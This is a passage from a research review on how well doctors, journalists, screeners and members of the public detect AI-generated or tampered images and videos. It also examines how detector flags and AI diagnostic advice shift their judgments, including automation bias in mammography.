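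Pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope, face similar difficulties. *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data* (Hartung, Reuter and colleagues, 2024) tested 816 people on eight real and eight AI-generated images of mouse kidney tissue, after telling them to expect fakes. The 526 "experts" were right 69.3% of the time and the 290 novices 54.5%. Most of the experts were undergraduates who had studied tissue images as part of a biomedical course, so the comparison shows that some familiarity helps, but it doesn't show how well practising pathologists would do. Ten of the experts got every image right, which is more than chance would explain.

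In *Delta Marches to autonomously learn histopathology rules by generative latent space traversals* (Nguyen, Panwar and colleagues, 2025), four experienced pathologists did no better than chance at telling 40 real patches of kidney-tumour tissue from 40 synthetic ones. As with the X-rays, skill at diagnosis did not carry over to spotting fakes. The pathologists graded how aggressive the tumour was with about 92% accuracy on both real and synthetic patches, measured against the researchers' own grading program.

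### Experience and training

The studies give little evidence that the most senior doctors are the best at spotting tampering. Tordjman and colleagues found no link between years of experience and accuracy, and neither did Cronshaw and Williams. Doctors in a relevant specialty did somewhat better. In Tordjman's study, radiologists who specialise in bones and joints were more accurate than the others, and in the Edinburgh study, those with a relevant specialty scored 80.7%, compared with 76.9% for the others.

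In one small study, trainee dermatologists recognised a fake skin photograph more often than experienced ones did. Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *When expertise fails*, showed 31 dermatologists four pictures of vitiligo, a disease that turns patches of skin white. One picture was AI-generated. Eight of the nine trainees recognised it as fake, compared with eight of the 22 experienced dermatologists. The experienced group included three leading vitiligo specialists, all of whom thought the fake was real.

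Shapiro and colleagues hypothesise that experts recognise the disease so quickly that they don't examine the picture critically. Their accuracy figures fit this poorly, because they imply that the senior doctors were suspicious, but of the wrong pictures. The three specialists between them called six of nine real photographs fake, and the other senior dermatologists did so in 34 of 57 cases. The residents also made many such errors, calling 12 of 27 real photographs fake. Because the study used only one fake image, it cannot establish that experience generally makes detection worse.

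After the researchers revealed which picture was fake, all three specialists pointed out that the hair on the white patches had kept its colour, though vitiligo often whitens hair too. None of the residents named this error. The specialists had the knowledge to catch the fake but did not use it until they knew which picture to doubt. A correct tamper flag might prompt the same search, but so might a false one, and an expert who looks for faults in a real image may well find some.

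Training people to spot fakes also had mixed effects, at least in Zhou and colleagues' 2021 mammogram study. Five breast radiologists completed five sessions. In the first, they looked at 100 images that they knew were authentic, to get used to the reduced resolution. In the second, they judged another 100 without knowing that these were all authentic too. In the third, they judged 436 images, half of which the researchers had altered by inserting or removing cancerous tissue. The fourth session was the training, in which they saw 100 real images, each next to its altered version and a picture of the difference between the two. In the fifth, they judged 440 new images, again half of them altered.

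| Years in breast imaging | Fakes caught, before and after training | Authentic images accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
| 13 | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 12 | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 7 | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| Under 1 | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

The 29% to 71% range in Zhou and colleagues' summary was measured before the training. Only the radiologist with 12 years of experience clearly improved afterward. The one with 13 years caught more fakes but also called more authentic images fake, by about the same amount. In signal detection terms, this reader mostly lowered their threshold for calling an image fake and got no better at telling fake images from authentic ones. After the training, the least experienced radiologist called authentic images fake more often than actual fakes.

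During the training, nobody told the radiologists what to look for, so each had to work out a rule alone. Zhou and colleagues think seeing the pairs side by side left some of them less sure what a real image looks like. Better teaching might help more, but extra time probably wouldn't, since the two radiologists who spent longest on the images were among the least accurate.

All 100 images in the second session were authentic, but three of the five radiologists called at least 40% of them fake. They saw shrunken images, and the answer sheet offered "not a real mammogram" as an option, which may have led them to expect some fakes. Even so, experts who are looking for tampering can mistake many authentic images for fakes.

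### Detectors on the same task

Tordjman and colleagues gave their X-rays to four general-purpose AI models from 2024 and 2025. On the ChatGPT images, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time, GPT-5 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. GPT-4o missed some of these fakes even though it had made them. On the RoentGen images, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 75.5%, according to Hall, and the four models' scores ranged from 52% to 89%. The better models did somewhat better than the average radiologist, while the weaker ones did barely better than chance.

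In the vitiligo study, ChatGPT-5 classified the fake it had generated as real. Gemini 3 Pro caught the fake but also called two of the three real photographs fake. Claude 4.5 Sonnet missed the fake at first, but after the researchers told it the image was synthetic, it listed all five biological errors they had identified beforehand. A fluent explanation of why an image is fake is therefore weak evidence that the program could have detected the fake by itself.

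Detectors built for medical images can do better. Li, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection*, assembled 116,000 images from six types of medical imaging, half of them fakes from 12 generators, and trained a detector on four fifths of them. They compared it with three specialists, who each judged 50 real and 50 fake images of each imaging type in their field. The radiologist was right 72% of the time and the detector 90%. The pathologist scored 74% against the detector's 96%, and the gastroenterologist 69% against 92%.

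The comparison favours the detector because it had trained on thousands of images from the same generators, whereas Li and colleagues describe no such preparation for the specialists. The study also tested only one specialist per field. Tordjman's radiologists differed by as much as 34 percentage points, so another radiologist might have matched the detector. The choice of detector matters at least as much as the choice of doctor. Li and colleagues trained seven existing detectors on the same images, and these averaged between 61% and 72%, no better than the specialists.

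An attacker can use a generator that the detector was not trained on. Li and colleagues tested their detector on 1,000 real retina images and 1,000 fakes from one such generator. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with an average of 91.6% on familiar kinds of fakes. A few labelled examples of the new fakes raised its accuracy by about two percentage points. The drop is small, but it comes from a single generator that the researchers chose. Mirsky and colleagues found that a method developed for photographs did not work on their altered CT scans without modification.

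Newer collections of fakes test this weakness more thoroughly. *CTForensics* (2026) has 75,990 CT images and covers ten generators. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on local edits, with 60,000 images in which one of ten editing programs has added or removed a lesion. In separate tests, Chen, He and colleagues leave four of the ten programs and every image with an added lesion out of the training. They report that their detector is 7.65% more accurate than strong earlier ones. It also marks the suspicious region before it gives a verdict, so a radiologist at least knows where to look.

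Sellers of detectors quote higher figures. AI or Not (2026), which sells one, announced that its product caught every fake in the image set that Tordjman and colleagues published and was 95% accurate overall. If half of that set was authentic, the product must have flagged about one authentic X-ray in ten. That is twice the false alarm rate of the detector in the theory section, so where fakes are rare, nearly all of the product's flags would be wrong.

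### From a test set to a flagged scan

None of these experiments puts readers in the position of the radiologist with the flagged chest scan. In almost every test at least a quarter of the images were fake, and usually half or more were. Most readers also knew that they were looking for fakes. In a hospital, where fakes are presumably rare and nobody expects them, doctors may miss more of them than these readers did. If doctors did search every scan for tampering, most of their alarms would be false because so few scans would be fake. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about their own results and advise reading them as a comparison between kinds of fake.

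The readers also had less to go on than a doctor usually has, because they judged images without the patient's earlier scans and could not order a repeat. A comparison image can help a good deal. Wang and colleagues took the fake X-rays that were built on real images and that a radiologist had missed, and showed each one next to a real X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists picked out the fake 79% to 84% of the time. But guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because they knew that exactly one of the two was fake. A doctor with one flagged scan has no such guarantee. These studies did not test comparison with an old scan of the same patient.

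Above all, nobody in these studies received a flag, which would mark a particular image as probably fake rather than warn that a set contains some fakes. A flag might make experts look harder, as the vitiligo specialists did once they knew the answer, or it might make them stop looking and agree. Because whatever triggers a detector may also mislead a reader, accuracy on flagged images could be well below the 70% or 75% that warned radiologists reach on ordinary ones.

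## Experiments in which people see a detector's verdict

In several experiments, researchers showed people a detector's verdict on an item and recorded what they did with it. Most of the participants were members of the public. The professionals were 24 journalists in the United States, a later group of journalists in Bangladesh, and 122 airport security screeners. None of these experiments tested doctors, security analysts or forensic examiners, so applying the results to the radiologist with the flagged chest scan takes some guesswork.

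### Judging a video, then seeing the verdict

*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) describes the largest of these experiments, which ran on a public website. The part with a detector had 9,492 participants, of whom 304 were paid and the rest had found the site on their own. They watched one video at a time, knowing that half were deepfakes, and moved a slider to show how confident they were that the video was fake or real. The site then showed them a detector's estimate of the probability that the video was fake, and they could move the slider again.

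The detector had won a contest with more than 2,000 entrants, and the 50 main videos came from the same contest. Each lasted ten seconds and showed an unknown actor saying something unremarkable, so participants had little to judge by except the picture.

The paid participants were right 66% of the time before seeing the detector's estimate and 73% of the time after. Before seeing it, they recognised 57% of the fakes and 75% of the real videos. Participants changed their confidence in 24% of trials, and in half of those the change was large enough to switch their answer between right and wrong. If these figures all describe the same trials, participants corrected nine or ten answers in every hundred after seeing the estimate and changed two or three from right to wrong.

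The paid participants took a median of 22 seconds to make their first judgement and 3 seconds to respond to the estimate. Three seconds is too short to rewatch a ten-second video, so in at least half the trials people reacted to the estimate without using it as a reason to look harder.

The detector alone was right on 80% of these videos, so someone who copied every verdict would have beaten the average participant. According to the paper's abstract, people with the detector's help were more accurate than either people or the detector alone, but that result comes from averaging many people's answers to each video, whereas a radiologist usually judges a flagged scan alone. The participants still had some reason not to rely fully on the detector, because on the contest's full set of 4,000 videos it was right only 65% of the time, about as often as the paid participants were without it.

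The experiment provides little evidence about false flags, because there seem to have been none among the 50 videos. The detector called 21 videos fake, and it correctly identified 21 fakes. It gave about seven others an even chance of being fake. Its clear mistakes were fakes that it classified as real. The most damaging was a blurry deepfake that it gave a 28% chance of being fake. Participants became 18% less accurate on that video after seeing the estimate.

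People's accuracy fell by an average of 2.7% on the ten videos where the detector was wrong or undecided, and rose by 10.4% on the other 40. Most of the ten verdicts were undecided, which gives people little reason to change their minds. The small average drop is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a detector is confident and wrong.

The conditions were also easier than real ones. *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility* describes tests of unaided viewers under conditions closer to everyday browsing: rare deepfakes, distracted viewers, and short or poor-quality videos. Each of these conditions made deepfakes harder to detect. People who can see less for themselves have more reason to rely on a detector, though poor video quality may also make the detector less accurate.

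### When the verdict is "real"

Groh and colleagues also showed participants deepfakes of two political leaders, Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin. The forgers had altered the leaders' lip movements to match invented speech, but the detector had been trained mainly on videos with swapped faces. It estimated a 2% chance that the Kim video was fake and an 8% chance that the Putin video was. After participants saw these estimates, the share of correct answers fell from 56% to 34% for the Kim video and from 70% to 55% for the Putin video.

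Participants could use evidence that the detector lacked, such as whether Putin would give a speech in English, whether the voice sounded like his, and whether he would say such a thing. Many still gave up a correct answer because of the detector's unexplained score. These are only two videos, but they are the experiment's clearest cases of the detector making a confident mistake, and in both it classed a fake as real.

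An attacker can try to cause this kind of mistake. The *Columbia Journalism Review* guide *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) describes research in which small adjustments, such as filters that smooth unnatural textures, helped fakes pass detectors. A careful forger can keep adjusting a fake until the available detectors classify it as real, so a "real" verdict is least reliable for the most carefully prepared fakes.

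Zhou and colleagues, whose deepfake study was mentioned in the first section, compared responses to "real" and "synthetic" verdicts directly. They recruited members of the American public online and analysed the answers of 390. Each participant judged 32 photographs of faces with one detector and 32 with another. The researchers described one detector as having a false alarm rate of 3% and the other 30%, but both were fictitious. Half the faces in each set were synthetic, and the researchers assigned the verdicts so that exactly half were wrong for real and synthetic faces alike, which made the verdicts uninformative.

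Half of the participants first read about two harms that deepfakes can cause, a faked kidnapping and cyberbullying. The table shows how often each group agreed with the verdicts.

| Verdict and group | Detector described as 3% | Detector described as 30% |
|---|---|---|
| "Synthetic", had read nothing | 59% | 53% |
| "Synthetic", had read about harms | 57% | 63% |
| "Real", had read nothing | 67% | 74% |
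| "Real", had read about harms | 70% | 72% |

For the "synthetic" rows, Zhou and colleagues define compliance as the number of synthetic images that participants identified as synthetic, divided by the number of images that the detector called synthetic. Taken literally, this could never exceed 50%, because half of the flagged images were real. Every reported figure is higher, so the table probably shows how often participants agreed with a flag, whether or not it was right.

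On that reading, worthless verdicts had a large effect on participants' judgments. Averaged over the four conditions, participants called a face real 71% of the time when the verdict was "real" and 42% of the time when it was "synthetic". Faces given either verdict were equally likely to be fake, so the verdict alone accounts for the difference of 29 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues' study cannot show that people trust a detector's reassurance more than its flags. Participants agreed with "real" more often than with "synthetic" in every condition, but the study did not measure how they judged the faces with no verdict, and they may simply be inclined to call faces real. If they would have called 57% of these faces real without a detector, then both verdicts moved them equally far, by about 0.37 on the threshold measure from the first section. Groh's paid participants called 57% of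 videos real before they saw any verdict, though that figure may not apply to photographs.

The practical danger is the same under either explanation. Participants accepted about seven in ten "real" verdicts, and half of those verdicts were on fakes. Someone who already expects an image to be authentic needs little persuading, and when the detector misses a forgery, its verdict matches that expectation. This seldom matters where tampering is rare, but it does matter when someone has a particular reason to forge the item.

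Both studies also showed people an explicit reassurance, such as the word "real" or a probability of 2%. Many detectors show no message when they find nothing, which may be less persuasive. Zhou and colleagues link their result to the "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some news headlines make the headlines without warnings look more accurate. So the absence of a warning can also reassure people, at least when they know that one would otherwise have appeared.

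### What people believed about the detector

Participants who had read nothing about harms followed the 30% detector's flags less often than the other detector's, but followed its "real" verdicts more often. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people took a detector with many false alarms to be one that misses few fakes. That inference is reasonable, since a detector with a low threshold flags more fakes as well as more real items, but it was wrong in this case, and the participants had been told nothing about misses. In the alarm experiments described in the theory section, where participants experienced false alarms rather than just reading about them, false alarms tended to make people trust the absence of an alarm less.

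The instructions also misdescribed the false positive rate. They explained a rate of 30% as meaning that 30 of every 100 photographs the detector called fake were real. That is the share of flags that are wrong, not the share of real photographs that are flagged. Participants were in effect told that one detector's flags were right 97% of the time and the other's 70%.

Anyone who believed this and could not tell the faces apart should have followed every flag from either detector, but Zhou's participants followed between 53% and 63%. Most students in the simulated chemical plant followed alarms of similar reliability, but they had practised with feedback and could not inspect the product. Zhou's participants had only been told how accurate the detector was, and they could see the faces, so many may have trusted their own impressions. Radiologists may do the same if their hospital only tells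 them that a detector is 97% accurate.

General distrust of AI probably played a part. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their trust in the two detectors at 3.75 and 3.62, and their trust in other people at 5.34. The better description raised trust so little that it seems unlikely to have changed anyone's behaviour.

The effect of the reading about harms is harder to interpret. The reading was meant to make deepfakes seem riskier, and participants who did it followed the 30% detector's flags more than the 3% detector's. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people who feel at risk prefer an overcautious detector. But at the end, participants who had done the reading rated the risk at 4.78 out of 7 and the others at 4.90, which is no real difference. The reading may have worked at first and its effect worn off over 64 photographs, or else the two groups behaved differently for some reason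 the study did not capture.

How much people rely on a verdict also depends on who gives it. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, an experiment on spotting AI-generated news, participants relied more on linguistic experts than on their peers. They preferred the experts to ChatGPT in some rounds, including an additional one in 2025, but not in others. Their accuracy improved mainly when they relied on good advice.

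Long use of a detector might also weaken a person's own judgement. Digital Watch's *MIT study warns of AI reliance in news verification* describes a month-long study in which 67 people assessed news headlines and pairs of images. They were 21% more accurate at detecting false information when a chatbot helped them, but they became worse at judging new items without help. The study was small, and a chatbot that discusses a headline is very different from a label on a scan. If the effect carries over, people could become worse at checking a detector the longer they work with it.

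### Journalists with a story to publish

Journalists are a better comparison for the radiologist than website visitors are, because checking whether material is authentic is part of their job. Sohrawardi, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Dungeons & Deepfakes*, had 24 US journalists play through breaking-news scenarios built around videos that might be fake. The journalists chose how to verify each video and whether to publish. They could use DeFake, a deepfake detector the researchers had built for newsrooms.

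South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes* gives a reporter's account of an early trial of the game. Scott Morgan played an editor at a large news agency who sees a tweet with a video in which Elon Musk announces that he is leaving Tesla. Sohrawardi, acting as game master, offered him checks and told him the result of each. The tweet came from Musk's real account. Nobody who could help answered the phone at Tesla, and a contact there knew nothing. The supposed successor's account had posted only once. Meanwhile the tweet kept spreading, and the screen kept showing three buttons that let Morgan publish the story as real, publish it as fake, or publish nothing.

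Morgan decided not to publish until he knew more, and it turned out someone had hacked the account. In two later scenarios he used the detector, which rated the videos as probably fake. He had already found the circumstances suspicious, and he credits his gut feeling more than the tool. He also admits that it was easier to be suspicious in a game where he expected trick videos.

According to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024), the 24 journalists in the main study mostly began with conventional methods, such as contacting established sources, and turned to the detector when they ran into obstacles, including lack of time. They were more thorough when a video could have a large social or political impact. Sohrawardi says that journalists should be able to verify any information from its context without such tools, but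 that this takes longer.

Because of this order of work, the journalists who use the detector have often run out of time or leads, so they are the least able to find out whether it is wrong. Those who have time to check a video in other ways need it less.

A few of the journalists relied on the detector too much. CJR, quoting the study, reports that this was especially likely in two situations, one of which was when the result agreed with the journalist's first instinct. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A matching verdict is some evidence that the instinct was right, but it is a poor reason to skip a phone call that could settle the question.

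The other was when the journalist's other checks were inconclusive. This is less clearly a mistake, because a journalist who has tried everything else and has a good detector may do better to follow it than to guess. It becomes a mistake if the detector is unreliable on that kind of video, or if the journalist publishes when they could have waited. An editor can usually hold a story for an hour, though another outlet may run it first. The radiologist with a patient on the way to surgery can't wait as long.

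Sohrawardi and colleagues observed that when the detector contradicted a journalist's other checks, the journalist often became less certain and could come to see the steps they had already taken differently. Some participants became suspicious of other characters in the scenario. A false flag could therefore do more damage than its weight as evidence would suggest. For example, a reporter might confirm a genuine video with the person who filmed it, see the flag, and begin to wonder whether that person is lying.

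A reporter who reasons well might also come to doubt a source, since a reliable flag should count as evidence against it. The question is how much doubt the flag justifies. Matthew Wright, one of the researchers, says in the University of Mississippi's *Journalism Dean Works to Help Newsrooms Spot AI-Generated Fakes* (2026) that even trained experts have difficulty with some fakes. When a source and a flag disagree, a reporter often cannot tell which is right by watching the video again.

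CJR describes tools that return results such as "85% human", which are difficult to interpret without knowing what data the detector was trained on and when it was last updated. A photograph labelled 30% artificial could be a serious forgery or a real picture whose colours were corrected with AI software. The journalist cannot tell from the label which part of the picture changed or whether the change affects its meaning.

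Sohrawardi later repeated the role-play with journalists in Bangladesh. Across the two countries, time pressure, the impact of the story, and explicit suspicions about a video affected how the journalists used the detector. He found that automation bias and confirmation bias were both common.

These sessions show how professionals use a verdict in their reasoning, which a website that records slider positions cannot show. They are less useful for estimating how often a professional will follow a false flag, because the main study had only 24 participants, who saw a run of suspicious videos with no real reputation at stake. The researchers advised against releasing deepfake detectors until journalists understand the tools' limits. Their caution carries some weight because they had reason to hope that their own tool would do well. Sohrawardi wants developers to describe the best and worst case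 for each tool, including the effects of poor lighting and heavy compression.

### Airport screeners and explosives alarms

Airport screeners look at an X-ray image of each cabin bag for a few seconds and decide whether the bag needs a search. Explosives can be hard to recognise in these images, and whoever packed one will have tried to hide it. Many airports therefore use software that marks possible explosive material in the image. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* describes this marking as an alert that supports the screener's search and decision, and adds that only a few studies have examined such aids.

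Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 working screeners on simulated bag screening. They varied the software's accuracy, its predictive value, and its d′, a measure from signal detection theory of how well it separates dangerous bags from harmless ones regardless of its threshold.

The professional screeners were confident when they performed well without help, and the software added little. They were less confident when they performed less well, and software with a high d′ then helped them a great deal. This is encouraging for tamper flags, because few experts can spot a good forgery by eye.

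How often screeners acted on an alarm depended on its predictive value. In one condition, the software had a false alarm rate of 20% and only 30% of its alarms were right. Screeners then ignored about half of the true alarms. Under the cost rule in the theory section, acting on such an alarm makes sense if a missed bomb is at least 2.3 times as bad as a needless search, and it is far worse than that. Ignoring an alarm was therefore justified only if the image gave screeners very strong evidence that the bag was harmless, and any such evidence was misleading for the true alarms they ignored.

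No real bombs were involved, and the screeners may have treated the task as a test of accuracy, in which a false alarm and a missed bomb count equally. If so, it made sense to ignore such alarms unless the image supported them. The experiment doesn't show whether they would ignore as many alarms at a checkpoint.

A checkpoint would also give people far more reason to dismiss alarms. If the software catches 90% of explosives, a predictive value of 30% and a false alarm rate of 20% imply that about 1 bag in 11 in the experiment contained an explosive. If 1 bag in a million did, the same software would raise about 220,000 false alarms for every true one. A screener could work for decades without seeing a true alarm and would be right to expect the next one to be false, but the airport would still need them to act on it.

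Hügli and colleagues recommend that when fewer than half of alarms are right, screeners should receive clear instructions on how to respond. This moves the decision from a screener judging one bag after many false alarms to someone who can weigh the consequences across all bags. The same reasoning applies to tamper flags wherever tampering is rare.

Airports can require staff to search every flagged bag because a false alarm takes little effort to resolve. Staff can open the bag or test it for traces of explosives and have an answer within minutes. Repeating a CT scan is more burdensome, and an analyst with the only copy of a log has no independent way to check it. A similar rule therefore works well in other settings only where an independent check is easy.

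An alarm can also draw attention to the wrong place. In another experiment with airport screeners, the explosives software sometimes marked a harmless spot in a bag that had a knife elsewhere in it. The screeners missed more knives in those bags than when the software marked nothing. The researchers suggest letting the software decide or giving screeners clear instructions, instead of asking them to judge explosives alarms from the image. A tamper detector that highlights part of a scan could similarly mislead a radiologist, by drawing their attention to an odd patch of noise and away from altered tissue or a real tumour.

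## Experiments and screening records: radiologists and AI advice

Most experiments that give radiologists AI advice are about disease, not tampering. For example, a program suggests that an image shows cancer, and the radiologist decides whether to agree. Radiologists have years of practice at finding cancer but almost none at finding forgeries, so these experiments show how far a program can sway experts who have good evidence of their own. They are only indirect evidence about radiologists who cannot see whether a tamper flag is right.

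### Wrong advice on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 and 2 mean no sign of cancer and 5 means that cancer is very likely. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The suggested rating was correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

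| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the advice was right, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when it was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow advice that overstated the danger. They scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the most experienced.

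The table also shows the opposite mistake, with radiologists giving a wrong rating about one time in five when the advice was right. If the percentages describe the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced group was right about 62% of the time overall and the very experienced group about 71%. Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time, so the inexperienced radiologists would have done better to follow the advice more often.

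The results are hard to apply elsewhere because the program's first ten suggestions were all correct, which is evidence that it is reliable. Someone who initially thought every level of accuracy equally likely should then expect the next suggestion to be right with a probability of 11/12, or 92%. The actual rate was 70%. Some of the trust that misled these radiologists was therefore a sensible response to an unrepresentative track record.

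Another limitation is that the AI was simulated. Real programs tend to fail on particular kinds of images, and radiologists may learn to be wary of those. Researchers can put an error on any image, including one that no real program would misread, which could make the errors easier or harder to catch. The experiment also doesn't measure how often a real program would be wrong.

According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with readings made without AI. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories can be hard to tell apart, so the radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms even without AI advice. The drop from 80% to 20% is between readings with right advice and readings with wrong advice, so it may overstate the harm of wrong advice compared with no advice.

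A later experiment used a real AI tool and also tested readers without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes this 2026 study by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and her colleagues. Ten readers judged 60 cases without help and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, while cameras tracked their eyes. The tool had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. The readers' median sensitivity on these fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. They also fixated on these images slightly less often with the tool, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47.

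On 14 healthy cases where the tool had marked something suspicious, the readers' specificity (the share of healthy cases they cleared) rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it, so its false marks did not have the same effect. One reason may be that the tool scored each mark out of 100 and displayed anything that scored 10 or more. In one healthy case it marked three places, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked a spot in that case without help, but only two did with the tool. Readers may have found a score of 35 reassuringly low.

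The numbers are small, but the result is a clear example of harmful reliance on the absence of a flag. It also matches older research. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) recount in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* that radiologists who used earlier detection software were more likely to miss cancers that the software had missed.

### Explanations and attitudes

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, who included Dratsch, tested two popular remedies for wrong advice: explaining the AI's suggestions and changing what radiologists think of AI. They had 92 radiologists rate both breasts in 15 mammograms. Eight of the 30 suggested ratings were wrong, six of them by a single category. The radiologists had to press a button to see a suggestion, and did so in 84% of cases. They were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong.

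To test the effect of explanations, the researchers showed one group only the AI's suggestions. A second group could also open a heatmap, which coloured the areas that had supposedly influenced the AI. A third could open both the heatmap and a chart of features such as the shape and margin of a lump. The three groups did not differ significantly in errors. Radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases that had one, but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%.

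This is a limited test of explanations, because a senior radiologist made the heatmaps and charts by hand. The heatmaps marked whatever was most likely to look diseased, even when the suggestion was wrong, so they could not expose a mistake by highlighting an irrelevant corner of the image, as a real heatmap sometimes might. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports a benefit, but it tested only four radiologists.

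To test attitudes, the researchers showed one group of radiologists a video about the strengths of medical AI, a second group a video about its weaknesses, and a third a video about both. A fourth group saw no video. Again, the groups did not differ significantly. Longer training may not be enough either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, includes a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

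A general warning about AI does not tell a radiologist which suggestions to doubt. These radiologists were right 64% of the time overall, while the AI's suggestions were right 73% of the time. When the radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time. A video that made them reject more suggestions at random would therefore have lowered their accuracy.

In this experiment, unlike the one by Dratsch and colleagues, experience with mammograms made no significant difference. The participants used their own screens. More than half of them read fewer than ten mammograms a week, so the sample may have had too few specialists to show a difference.

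### Advice after a first opinion

Wrong advice did less harm in an experiment where people had to give an answer before seeing the advice. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Radiographers, a separate profession from radiologists, take X-rays and sometimes interpret them. Each participant judged whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality. They then saw a heatmap, and then the AI's verdict with its percentage confidence, and could change their answer at each step.

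| Participants | Accuracy before and after, AI right | Accuracy before and after, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.2%, 62.6% | 62.3%, 57.5% |
| Students | 44.3%, 57.3% | 59.0%, 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers | 50.5%, 65.2% | 68.6%, 64.3% |

Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. The fall was 9.6 points among students and 4.3 among qualified radiographers. Only the overall gain was statistically significant. Students said the AI's verdict had changed their mind in 33% of cases, compared with 19% for qualified radiographers.

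Answering first may have protected the participants from wrong advice, though there are other explanations. The AI had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations, and it gave one wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence. Participants' trust in it fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale during the study, so they may have followed it less because they had seen it make mistakes.

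The participants' accuracy was also close to guessing, perhaps because of their screens. About 43% used a mobile phone and 43% a home computer, while only 3% used the kind of display hospitals use for diagnosis. The effects could be much larger or smaller in a reading room.

Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, also asked why people changed their answers. Ten radiology residents rated 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later they saw the same images again, along with their earlier ratings and the output of a commercial AI. They changed 216 of 2,230 ratings (9.7%). About 61% of the changes brought the rating closer to that of two experts, and 37% took it further away.

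For 37% of the changed ratings, the residents said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. For 32%, they said they had trusted the AI over their own first judgement, and for the rest they gave another reason or an unclear one. Residents can check an overlooked finding once the AI points it out, but trusting the AI over their own judgement is deference. Nobody can check a flag for tampering that nobody can see, so such a flag could only work through deference.

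The AI changed the residents' confidence more often than their ratings. In 325 cases they kept the rating and changed only how sure they were, and in 83% of these they cited trust in the AI. About three fifths of these changes came when the AI had found nothing. Most changes in confidence were increases, so some residents probably treated the lack of AI findings as support for what they already thought. The study had no group that looked at the images twice without the AI, and a second look could also have made residents more confident.

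### Giving advice too little weight

Other research suggests that radiologists give AI advice too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists gave a probability for each of several abnormalities, such as a cloudy patch in the lung. The researchers varied whether they saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

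The AI was a real program and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its probabilities, their estimates were about 18% closer to those probabilities, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average effect was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI's advice helped when it gave an abnormality a very low probability, and did harm when the probability was in the middle of the range. Extra information cannot, on average, harm someone who weighs it correctly, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's probabilities with their own readings incorrectly.

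To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists reached their final odds:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds from own reading)

The likelihood ratio is the number by which the AI's verdict should multiply the odds, like the 18 in the tampering example in the theory section. Someone who reasons perfectly has b and d both equal to 1, and counts only what the AI adds to their own reading. The best-fitting model had b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. In this model, the radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence deserves. (Other studies use a simpler measure, weight of advice, which is how far a person's estimate moves towards the adviser's.)

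In the model, radiologists also wrongly treated the AI's verdict as independent evidence. Both judgments were based on the same X-ray, so they often relied on the same features. A radiologist who ignores this overlap counts those features twice.

An invented case shows how these two mistakes can lead to both overuse and underuse. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%, and the AI then puts it at 40%. The AI's figure corresponds to odds of 2 to 3, compared with 1 to 9 for the average patient, so its likelihood ratio is 6. With the estimated weights, the radiologist raises the estimate to about 43%.

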